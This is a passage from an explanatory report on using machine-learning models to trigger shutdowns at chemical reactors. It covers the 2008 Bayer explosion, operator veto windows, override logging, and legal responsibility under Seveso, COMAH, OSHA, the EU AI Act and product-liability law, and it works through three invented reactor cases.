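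On 28 August 2008, staff were starting the unit with a new control system and a new residue treater. Nobody had put clean solvent into the vessel. At about 4 a.m. an operator opened the feed by hand, with the temperature interlock bypassed. The programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed as well. Because of faults upstream, the feed contained up to 40% methomyl, nearly twice the usual amount. Staff had not reviewed laboratory results showing that too much methomyl was reaching this part of the plant. The night shift also did not tell the day shift that the vessel was filling.

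After an operator started the circulation pump that evening, the temperature climbed for almost four hours. A closed valve kept steam out of the heater and all the heat came from the decomposing chemicals, but the operator at the controls thought the heater was working. The temperature had also looked right at Griesheim, where steam heating hid the absence of a reaction.

The high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The operator suspected a blocked vent, sent two colleagues to check it and switched to full cooling. The vessel exploded at 10:33. One colleague died at the scene, the other died 41 days later, and eight more people were injured.

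The CSB calls the temperature and circulation interlocks the most important layer of protection against this accident. Bypassing the temperature interlock had been harmless in earlier start-ups because the vessel already held hot solvent. But the interlock also prevented anyone from feeding a cold, empty vessel, and routinely bypassing it removed that protection. Repeated bypasses of one function are good evidence that something is wrong with the equipment or the limit. A stronger heater or a properly analysed lower limit would have removed the reason for the bypasses.

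CSB's accounts differ on what managers knew. The investigation report states that management was too remote from the process to know about the bypassing. In its press release, CSB (2011) quotes its investigations manager as saying that earlier bypasses had happened "with managers' knowledge". The supervisors who left themselves logged in must have known something, so the two statements may refer to different levels of management. A shared log-in makes it impossible to tell afterwards who switched a function off.

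After a fatal explosion at the unit in 1993, under an earlier owner, investigators had already recommended better procedures for bypassing interlocks during start-up. CSB asked Bayer to make its hazard analyses cover the risk that staff will deliberately bypass safeguards. It also asked for an independent review of the site's control rooms, including displays, fatigue and training. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* records that Bayer reported carrying out all the review's recommended improvements, and that CSB closed this item in April 2013.

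During that unit's earlier start-ups, the feed repeatedly opened below the minimum temperature without causing harm. A model trained on data from those start-ups could have learned to treat the bypass as normal. Engineers who prepare training data from a plant's history also need its bypass log.

### Should operators be able to cancel a protective action?

If about 20 of every 21 actions the model takes are false, a cancel button lets an operator who recognises most of the false ones save a great deal of production and avoid several risky restarts. It also reduces the pressure to bypass the model, since operators who can't stop one false trip may ask for the whole model to be switched off. A supervisor who has lost three batches that month may agree to this.

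An early action usually comes while the reactor temperature is still normal, and an operator would cite that first as a reason to cancel. But a reading that operators have learned to trust can mislead them, as at Three Mile Island. Production pressure also favors cancelling, since the loss from a trip is certain and immediate.

The consent calculation from earlier gives a rough answer. If one warning in 21 is real and the operator judges nine in ten correctly, a veto is worth having when a missed action costs less than

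(20 × 0.9) / (1 × 0.1) = 180 times a wrong one.

If the model is the last defence against a $200 million accident and a trip costs $0.5 million, the ratio of the two costs is 400 and the operator should have no veto. If a working fixed-limit trip and relief valve back up the model, a missed action costs about as much as a wrong one, and the veto is clearly worthwhile. If the operator can't tell real warnings from false ones, the highest ratio at which a veto is worthwhile drops from 180 to 20, and switching the model off would work just as well as a veto. The nine-in-ten figure is a guess, and the calculation leaves out injuries and the cost of waiting for the veto window to pass.

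None of this supports letting operators cancel the fixed-limit trip, which often has only the relief valve behind it.

#### Starting and stopping a shutdown

An unnecessary shutdown usually ruins a batch and requires a restart, while stopping a necessary one can destroy the vessel. A completed shutdown also leaves the plant in a state that engineers analysed in advance. If someone interrupts it, the reactor may be half cooled with only some valves moved, and probably nobody has studied that combination.

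One person should be able to start a shutdown with a single movement, without answering any on-screen prompts. Cancelling a shutdown should take a deliberate sequence of steps, and a second person should be required before material flows again. The shutdown button should start the full sequence analysed for that process, because closing every valve would be dangerous in some processes. A hinged cover over the button prevents slips like those in the formaldehyde simulator and delays the shutdown in a real emergency by only about a second.

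### Rules for the invented reactor

The company can now assign each action its own degree of human control.

| Action (illustrative) | What triggers it | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the feed | The model's score passes a low threshold | No veto. The operator can reopen the feed after checking temperature and accumulation |
| Cool to the 70 °C floor | The same score, with the feed already shut | No veto. The operator can reverse it at any time by the fixed sequence |
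| Full shutdown, with full jacket cooling below the floor | The model's prediction passes a higher threshold | Cancel within an 11-minute veto window |
| Fixed-limit trip | Two of three temperature transmitters read above the limit | Nothing until the reset |

The earlier rules let operators veto full jacket cooling. Cooling to the temperature floor doesn't need a veto, because the limiter has already shut the feed and the operator can undo the cooling without losing the batch.

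These first two actions also allow enough time for the veto window. With the feed shut and the reactor at 70 °C, the temperature would reach 85 °C in the worst case, and the time to maximum rate from there is about 137 minutes, compared with 58 in normal running. The eleven minutes for the operator and five for the coolant fit easily within that time. These times assume the usual chemistry. If someone has loaded the wrong material, the time to maximum rate could be much shorter, and the fixed-limit trip has to cover that case.

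Operators get no veto window in phases that may leave less than 16 minutes, such as the period after someone has warmed the overcooled batch back up. At the start of each phase, the screen would show which rule applies, so that operators know before a countdown starts.

If the operator cancelled the full shutdown, the feed would stay shut and the temperature would stay at the floor until the operator made a separate decision, with its own checks, to resume the batch. Even if cancelling was a mistake, the reactor would therefore be cooled and without feed, and its trip would still work.

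If nobody answers, the shutdown goes ahead. Silence should lead to the safer outcome because it may only mean that the operator has not seen the message. In the formaldehyde simulator, for example, some participants overlooked the acknowledgement button.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

Nine agencies from seven countries wrote the guidance that CISA published with the Australian Signals Directorate on 3 December 2025. Most are cybersecurity or intelligence bodies, and none is a chemical safety regulator. The guidance is voluntary and covers all critical infrastructure, including dams and traffic systems.

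It advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It suggests having a person step in when a safety threshold is reached, sensors disagree or the plant's state changes, but it does not specify how much time that person needs. A company could follow this advice by requiring approval for every action and still make the invented reactor more dangerous in the phases where an operator has four minutes to act. The reactor rules above follow the spirit of the advice, since the two automatic actions are mild and a person can stop the severe one.

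The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" and that other AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone. They also report that some modern controllers already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies and maintaining a known safe state, but they do not name any plants.

Several recommendations are specific enough to put into a design:

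- The log should record the AI's decisions under an identity of its own, distinct from any person or ordinary machine.
- The company should know the expected rates of false positives and false negatives, and compare the false positives with the base rate of real events.
- Safety and emergency procedures should cover the new ways in which the plant can fail, including how to bypass or replace the AI.
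- Contracts should let the company switch AI features off, and vendors should disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

CISA expects that, as companies gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from set points to detecting more sophisticated faults. In context, this may refer only to monitoring the AI. If it also applies to trips, it would conflict with Koelemij, who wants protection layers to stay deterministic and separate from adaptive software. Replacing set points would also remove trips whose reason an operator can read in one line. A company can add the more sophisticated detection and keep the set points.

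### Drills, manual practice and override records

In the hypothetical plant, all the operators together would see about two of the model's shutdowns a year, nearly all of them false alarms. They can't learn to judge warnings from that experience, so most of the learning has to happen in drills.

A drill for a learned model should start on the simulator's ordinary screen, unlike Bridges' card drills, and other alarms should be arriving, because noticing the message is part of the task. The cases should include false warnings that the operator ought to cancel, real warnings that appear while the reactor temperature is normal, a sensor fault that causes a model error, and a model that stops halfway through a cooling sequence. Instructors need to explain that real warnings are more common in the drill than in the plant, or operators may expect them too often at work.

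CISA recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, including vibration and temperature sensors and their own senses. At the hypothetical reactor, an operator could send a colleague to listen to the stirrer before the veto window closes. A drill would show whether anyone can get there and report back within ten minutes.

Operators need training on each new version of the model or its screen. Bayer had used a simulator to train operators formally on its new control system for a neighbouring unit, and assumed that this would carry over to the methomyl unit. Training there was brief and largely self-directed. Some units of measurement had changed, and operators stuck paper conversion sheets to the console. One told CSB that "we were pretty much guessing". Amazu and colleagues recommend retraining after every update, particularly if the wording on the screen has changed.

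Operators also need to practice manual control on the real plant. For one shift a month, the company could switch the model to advice only and have operators run the batch themselves, with the interlocks and the fixed-limit trip active. This would also test the fallback. It will probably waste some steam or lower product quality, and the first shifts should avoid phases with high accumulation.

#### What the override rate can show

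A company should record every action the AI announces, whether the operator cancelled it, how long the operator took to respond, and what a later investigation found. Each case needs an investigation because the cancellation rate alone cannot show whether operators judge well. Response time is useful because an operator who cancels within five seconds has probably not looked at the measurements.

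For years, the company will have few announced shutdowns to learn from. Even if operators cancel none of the first ten, the true cancellation rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Drills can provide more data, but the company should report their results separately, since people behave differently when they know they are being tested.

Bypasses give a faster signal. The company can track how many hours the model is bypassed each month and which functions operators most often ask to bypass. A third request to bypass the same function within three months might trigger an engineering review. At Bayer, tracking like this could have led someone to the weak heater.

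If managers use these records to call operators into disciplinary interviews for cancelling shutdowns, operators will stop using the veto. Operators would be more likely to make honest entries if managers reviewed results by crew and by phase of the batch, and named individuals only when someone had knowingly broken a rule. A cancellation that turns out to be wrong should be investigated like a near miss, starting with what the screen showed at the time.

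## Who is responsible when the model is wrong?

When a machine-learning model shuts down a healthy plant or misses a dangerous upset, "who is responsible?" can mean who had to prevent the harm, who pays for it, whom the courts punish, or whom people blame. The answers often differ, as they did after the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England on 11 December 2005.

At the Buncefield oil depot in 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank because a level gauge had stuck and a separate switch that should have cut off the supply did not work. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, which the firm that installed it had not understood. The explosion and fire injured 43 people. In 2009 the High Court held the oil company Total liable for the negligence of the supervisor on duty. In 2010 a criminal court fined five companies, and no individual was a defendant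 in the case. Total was fined £3.6 million, and the maker and the installer of the switch were fined £1,000 each.

| Question | What usually decides it | Does it depend on fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prevent the harm? | Safety law, before anything happens | No |
| Who pays? | Contracts, negligence law, product liability | Often, but not for a defective product |
| Whom do the courts punish? | Criminal and regulatory law | On a breach of duty, and for individuals usually on carelessness or worse |
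| Whom do people blame? | Investigators, colleagues, the press | It should, but people also blame whoever acted last |

### The company's duties

The European Union's Seveso III Directive (2012/18/EU) covers sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities. The company running the site, which the directive calls the "operator", must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and must be able to prove this to the authorities at any time. Its safety management system must include procedures for alarm management and temporary stoppages, and a shutdown triggered by a model would affect both. The operator must also review its safety documents and inform the authority of any updates before making a modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards.

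Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) impose the same basic duty. HSE, which enforces them with the environmental regulators, interprets "all measures necessary" as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. British courts have long held that a company can omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This test is stricter than the earlier threshold calculations, which gave a dollar of lost production the same weight as a dollar of damage.

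If HSE prosecutes under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the company has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. This is hard to prove when nobody can explain why the model failed. Employees have a duty under the same Act to take reasonable care, and directors can be guilty if an offence results from their consent, connivance or neglect.

OSHA, the US federal workplace safety regulator, has more detailed rules. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119) applies to listed chemicals above threshold quantities and, with exceptions, to 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place.

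The standard requires written procedures that state when an emergency shutdown is necessary and assign responsibility for it to "qualified operators", so that the shutdown is safe and timely. The US rule on chemical risks to the public, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Operating procedures* (2024), contains the same clause.

This clause does not rule out automatic trips, because the standard also lists emergency shutdown systems and interlocks among the equipment a company must maintain. A sensible reading is that a named, trained person remains responsible for shutdown even if a machine usually carries it out. Relying on that person alone could defeat the clause's purpose when they have too little time to respond, as in the overcooled batch at 120 °C.

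#### Is a retrained model a change?

OSHA's rules on managing change matter most for a learned model, since the company may replace it every year. Before changing technology, equipment or procedures, the company has to consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating steps, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The company also has to inform and train affected staff before the process restarts.

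The exception is a "replacement in kind", which the eCFR defines as one that satisfies the design specification. A new valve of the same type clearly qualifies. A supplier could argue that a retrained model does too, if the specification requires only software that detects upsets. But the new version may trip on readings that did not trip the old one, and operators trained on the old version would not expect it. The company can avoid the argument by writing the approved version and its measured error rates into the specification. It also needs a contract that bars the supplier from sending updates to the plant without approval.

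Other parts of the standard would apply with little adaptation. A team has to analyse what happens if protective controls fail, consider human factors, and repeat the analysis at least every five years. A model retrained annually could go through five versions in that time, so the company would rely on its change procedure to catch new hazards between analyses. The company also has to investigate incidents that could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release. If the model missed a runaway reaction and the fixed-limit trip stopped it, the incident would probably count, even though nobody was hurt.

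OSHA can fine employers but not employees. Criminal charges under its governing Act generally require a wilful violation that killed an employee.

### HSE's position on AI

HSE has not written separate rules for AI. It regards existing law as sufficient because most of that law sets goals without prescribing a technology. A company whose use of AI affects workplace safety must assess the risks, including cyberattacks, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE Network's *A look at the HSE’s regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that HSE outlined this approach in January 2026.

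HSE describes a dutyholder as the person or organisation that creates a risk and is legally responsible for controlling it. For a learned trip, that is mainly the company that connects it to the valves. The supplier may also have duties, since HSE regulates the design and supply of workplace machinery and equipment too. It is less clear how these duties apply to software sold on its own.

HSE is still gathering evidence. It has studied about 250 cases of AI in development or use, and Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* lists control of equipment and process plant as one of the four main areas. HSE has also examined AI in process safety, with support from the government's AI Security Institute. For 2026/27 it plans new guidance on how the law applies to AI, as well as research into how people in major-hazard industries perform when they leave some of their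 thinking to a machine.

HSE wants companies to manage AI risk like any other risk. The advantage is that a company can't escape its duties by using a technology the law does not mention. But HSE's statement doesn't specify an acceptable error rate for a learned trip or a minimum time for an operator to respond, so for now each company has to justify its own figures.

### When the EU AI Act applies

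The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its main safety requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. One way a system can qualify is through a list of uses that includes critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, this covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on the list. Some AI at a chemical site that also supplies heat or electricity to the public might be covered, but AI used on the site's reactors would not qualify merely because the reactors are dangerous.

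The other route is through product law. The AI must be a product regulated by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. Those laws cover pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in chemical plants.

#### Safety components after the July 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A component now performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or performance does not count, but any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does, whatever the supplier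 intended it for.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that triggers a "safe stop" when dangerous conditions arise, which is close to a plant shutdown triggered by a learned model. The Commission determines a system's intended purpose from the supplier's instructions, technical documents and sales material. A vendor that advertises emergency shutdown has therefore declared a safety function, even if the small print describes its software as advice.

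The draft counts false positives, false negatives, drift and late outputs as malfunctions, but they matter only if they endanger people or property, not if they cause purely financial loss. A false trip that only ruins a batch would not make the model a safety component, but one that could lead to a dangerous restart might.

| Model | Safety function? | Could its failure endanger people? | Safety component? |
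|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that shuts the feed in an upset | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controller that saves steam by moving valves | No | Depends on the process and the protection behind it | Possibly |
| Adviser that suggests responses to alarms | Depends on what the supplier claims for it | Possibly, if operators rely on it | Unclear |
| Dashboard that reports energy use | No | No | No |

These classifications apply the draft's reasoning to chemical plants and are not the Commission's own. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission published the draft on 19 May, before the amendments, so the draft still quotes the old definition. The draft's introductory part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), notes that the guidelines are not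 binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

For the high-risk rules to apply, the model must be a safety component and the product must need an outside assessment. Under the Pressure Equipment Directive (2014/68/EU), devices that shut equipment down to keep it within its limits are safety accessories, and most of these need an outside assessment. But the directive does not cover a user's assembly of pressure equipment on its own site and under its own responsibility. A company that builds a model in-house and connects it to an old reactor may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. A supplier selling the same model could fall within them, because the European Commission says add-ons, updates and remote services can qualify. The danger to the neighbours is the same in both cases, and Seveso's duties apply to both.

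#### Dates and existing models

The amendments delay the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. For machinery, the Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules themselves, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

A model already in use by the deadline stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Union extends the exemption to later units of the same type and model. The exemption gives companies a reason to install a model before the deadline and leave it unchanged, even if conditions in the plant drift away from its training data. The amendments don't specify whether retraining the same kind of model on newer data counts as a significant design change.

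AI suppliers and companies that use AI must already take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who work with it, whether or not the model is high-risk. The amendments relaxed this duty, and it does not require a company to guarantee that any particular operator reaches a set level.

#### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

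- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that the company has to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

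Neither article gives the operator a right to veto every action in advance. For the invented reactor, the company could argue that an operator has enough control over the early feed stop and mild cooling if they can safely reverse both. The requirement to bring the system to a halt in a safe state is harder to meet, because stopping the model's software while the coolant valve is open does not make the reactor safe. The designer therefore has to specify what each valve does after the software stops.

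Article 14 also sets no minimum time for the operator to respond. A supplier could provide a clear screen and a cancel button but leave the operator 4 minutes for a decision that takes 11. Regulators and courts would decide whether that counts as effective oversight, but given the evidence on diagnosis times, it should not.

### Who pays

The EU's new rules on defective products explicitly include software, and people injured by a product do not have to prove that its maker was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected from 9 December in May 2026. A model put into service earlier stays under the older rules, which don't mention software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive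 2024/2853*.

The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damaged property, but not for property used exclusively for professional purposes. If a reactor exploded, an injured operator or a neighbour with a damaged house could claim from the model's supplier. The chemical company could not claim under the directive for its reactor, the lost batch or lost production.

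A company that develops a model for its own use counts as a manufacturer under the directive, so its injured neighbours could bring a product claim against it directly.

#### Proving that a model was defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning. If its purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. This matters for missed trips, though not every missed trip is a defect.

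An injured neighbour could hardly prove what went wrong inside a neural network. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, such as training records and override logs. If the supplier fails to comply, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if they are excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The supplier can challenge either presumption.

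Suppliers can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. They cannot avoid it by blaming a later software update that they controlled. The contract between the supplier and the company cannot limit what an injured person recovers.

A mistake by someone else at the plant does not reduce the supplier's liability if the product was also defective. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. An injured operator who had cancelled a correct action because of a defective display could therefore receive less compensation than a neighbour hurt in the same accident.

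Claims under the directive normally expire after ten years, which is short for a system that protects against rare events. If dangerous conditions arise at random, once in ten years on average, there is a 37% chance that none occurs in the model's first ten years. A defect could therefore stay hidden until the right to claim has expired, although a substantial modification starts a new period.

#### The company's own losses

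The company has to recover its own losses through its contract with the supplier, its insurance or national negligence law. Suppose the invented reactor's model costs $300,000 a year and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fee. Two false trips a year, at the earlier figure of $500,000 each, would cost the company $1 million. It could recover at most $300,000 of that from the supplier, even if the supplier accepted fault for both. The supplier would therefore have little financial reason to reduce false trips further. Cutting the fee after each confirmed false trip would give it a reason, but could also encourage it to make the model less sensitive, so that the model missed more real upsets. The company could reduce that incentive by having someone other than the supplier set the threshold.

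In the United States, workers' compensation usually pays injured employees without proof of fault and stops them from suing their employer. They can often still sue the supplier of a defective product, so the supplier can become the main defendant even if the employer made the worse mistake.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. People are responsible for a machine's actions only if they know enough to predict its behaviour and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine has that knowledge, and so does a user who follows the manual. But if a machine changes its own rules while it works, neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do. Society then has to either give up such machines or accept that it cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for some of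 their actions.

This argument is strongest for a model that keeps learning while in use. The company can weaken the argument by freezing the model between approvals. Engineers can then replay any set of readings and get the same output, though they still cannot predict the output for readings they have never tried.

Critics reply that people can be responsible for using a machine whose individual actions they cannot predict. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues this about a commander who orders the use of an autonomous weapon. Chemical companies already accept a similar responsibility. They know that a valve will sometimes fail to close but cannot predict when, and nobody thinks this uncertainty excuses them when it fails.

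The comparison with a valve is imperfect because the company knows roughly how often valves fail, but it probably has not tested a learned model on enough varied demands to know how often the model fails. The company can still know that it lacks this evidence. If it relies on the model anyway, identifiable people made that decision and can be held responsible for it.

A gap in responsibility can remain even when a company takes proper care. It could keep every other protection layer, test the model well and still suffer an accident that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame, just as nobody may deserve it for a hidden crack in a well-inspected vessel, but the law can still require someone to pay.

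Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that holding someone responsible includes demanding an explanation and correcting what went wrong, as well as assigning blame. John Danaher (2016), in *Robots, law and the retribution gap*, is less optimistic. He expects people to want someone to punish even if nobody deserves it, which creates a risk of scapegoating.

#### The operator as a crumple zone

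*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system may be blamed when it fails, even if that person had little control. This can protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of the paper's main cases is Three Mile Island, where the operators' training and a misleading panel light contributed to their mistake.

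Elish's cases show that this happens, but not how often. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which people judged crashes of cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine. When only one made an error, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, people blamed the machine less. The public's judgements about cars may not carry over to professional investigations of chemical plants, and at Buncefield the courts punished only companies.

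The crumple zone is still a useful warning about veto windows. If the window is too short for the operator to judge the action, the log will still record that a person could have intervened. A company that wants to treat its operators fairly should either give them enough time or record the decision as the model's.

#### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for people to be properly in control of a system. The first, called tracking, is that the system responds to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second is that it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands its abilities and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

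A fixed-limit trip meets the tracking and tracing conditions fairly easily because it responds to a dangerous temperature and the engineer who chose the limit can explain it. A learned model fails the tracking condition if it trips on a harmless batch because deposits on the jacket have changed the readings. It fails the tracing condition if the engineers who trained it don't understand the plant and the managers who approved it don't understand the model.

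Neither condition requires an operator to approve each action. An automatic feed stop can be under meaningful human control if its designers understood when it would act and gave operators a safe way to reverse it. Asking an operator for approval with four minutes left may not meet the conditions, even though a person presses the button. This account suits a process plant better than a rule that a human must always decide.

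It does not specify how much understanding is enough, though. A company could name one engineer as responsible for the model without giving that engineer access to its training data or the power to switch it off. The engineer would then take the blame for errors they had little power to prevent, and their signed approval would mean nothing if they could not have refused it.

### Three cases at the invented reactor

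All three cases are illustrative. They assume that the new product liability rules apply, and they leave out some of the safeguards proposed earlier for the reactor.

#### A false trip and a bad restart

The model wrongly shuts the reactor down 1 hour 40 minutes into the feed. The operator sees a normal reactor temperature but can't explain the other readings, so they let the shutdown run. Later checks find no fault. The reactor is now at 60 °C. Following a restart procedure that predates the model, the operator resets the trip and resumes the feed. By the end of the feed, the accumulation is 40%. When steam warms the mixture back to 80 °C, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, the relief valve opens and the release injures a contractor.

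The operator had 3 hours 20 minutes in which stopping the feed would have helped, but had no reason to stop it. The screen showed a cool reactor and a steady flow, with no estimate of the accumulation. An experienced chemist might have noticed that the batch was releasing too little heat, but the company should not have depended on that.

The company had the clearest duty to prevent this accident. It should have revised the restart procedure when it added the model, and an interlock that stops the feed in a cold reactor would have blocked the mistake. A regulator would probably focus on the unrevised procedure and the missing interlock.

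The contractor could claim against the supplier, but would have to show that the false trip was a defect. If the supplier had warned of about two false trips a year, one false trip may not be enough to prove a defect. A claim against the company over the restart looks easier. Investigators might still record the cause as "operator restarted feed in cold reactor", which would be accurate but omit who wrote the procedure. Blaming the operator would be reasonable if the screen had shown the accumulation and the procedure had forbidden feeding below a stated temperature.

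#### A missed runaway

In this case, the stirrer loses a blade and unmixed reactant builds up. The model classifies the batch as normal because its training data contained no such failure. When the temperature alarm sounds, the operator has eight minutes to respond but needs 13. The fixed-limit trip acts, but its feed valve has seized, and the release injures two operators.

The company had started testing that valve every two years instead of every year because it regarded the model as extra protection. By the earlier formula, this doubled the valve's probability of failure on demand from 0.01 to 0.02. If a dangerous condition occurs once every ten years and only stopping the feed can prevent an accident, valve failures would lead to an accident every 500 years on average, instead of every 1,000. The model could not offset this increase even if it detected every upset, because it closes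 the same valve.

The operators could not have known much. Stirrer torque was 20% low on a trend several screens away, but no alarm drew attention to it, and all seemed well because the model gave no warning. The students in the flight simulator experiment also missed many events that their automatic aid did not flag. It would be unfair to blame the operators for relying on the model unless the company had trained them to check the torque themselves and given them time to do it.

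A product claim is strongest here because the model was meant to prevent damage and failed to do so. Stirrer failures are so well known that the supplier could hardly argue that the weakness was undiscoverable. The supplier's position would be better if it had told the company in writing that the model had never been trained on a stirrer failure, because the company would then have relied on the model for an upset it knew the model might not detect. Even without such a warning, the company would be responsible for how often it tested its emergency shutdown equipment, since OSHA's standard requires the testing frequency to follow good engineering practice and the manufacturer's recommendations.

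#### A cancelled shutdown

In the last case the model is right. It signals a full shutdown while the reactor temperature is still normal. The operator checks the motor current, has a colleague listen to the stirrer, finds nothing wrong and cancels the shutdown after six minutes. But a delivery driver had filled a storage tank with the wrong material, which is now in the reactor. The reaction runs away, the fixed-limit trip acts too late and the release through the relief valve injures the colleague.

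Before the checks, the chance that the warning was real was about 1 in 21. Suppose these checks find nothing wrong in 90% of false warnings and 30% of real ones. After clean checks, the chance of a real upset is

(1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.9) = 1.6%.

Whether a 1.6% probability justified cancelling the shutdown depends on the protection behind the model. With an effective trip and relief valve, the threshold for a shutdown in the earlier calculation was about 97%, so cancelling was right. If the model was the last defence, the threshold was 0.25%, and the operator should have let the shutdown go ahead. The fixed-limit trip was too slow for this wrong material. The engineers could have worked that out when they designed the veto, but the operator could not have done so in 11 minutes. The operator decided carefully with the information available, although the outcome was bad.

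The company would probably pay. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and the company might itself have been negligent in giving the operator a veto over a shutdown that its other layers of protection could not replace. A model that gave a correct warning is not obviously defective, so the supplier would face a product claim only if the model's display had misled the operator. The firm that delivered the wrong material might also owe compensation.

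Different facts would change how much blame the operator deserves. An operator who cancelled within five seconds without checking anything would be careless, although a manager who had complained about three lost batches that month would share the blame. An operator who borrowed a password to bypass the fixed-limit trip would have knowingly broken a rule, and punishment might be fair.

An investigator who already knows about the injury will find it hard to excuse the operator's decision to cancel. James Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial accidents, recommended asking whether a similarly qualified person would have acted differently in the same circumstances. The company can test this by showing the saved screen and the results of the checks to ten operators from other shifts, without telling them what happened next. If eight of them also cancel, disciplining the operator on duty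 would not fix the cause.
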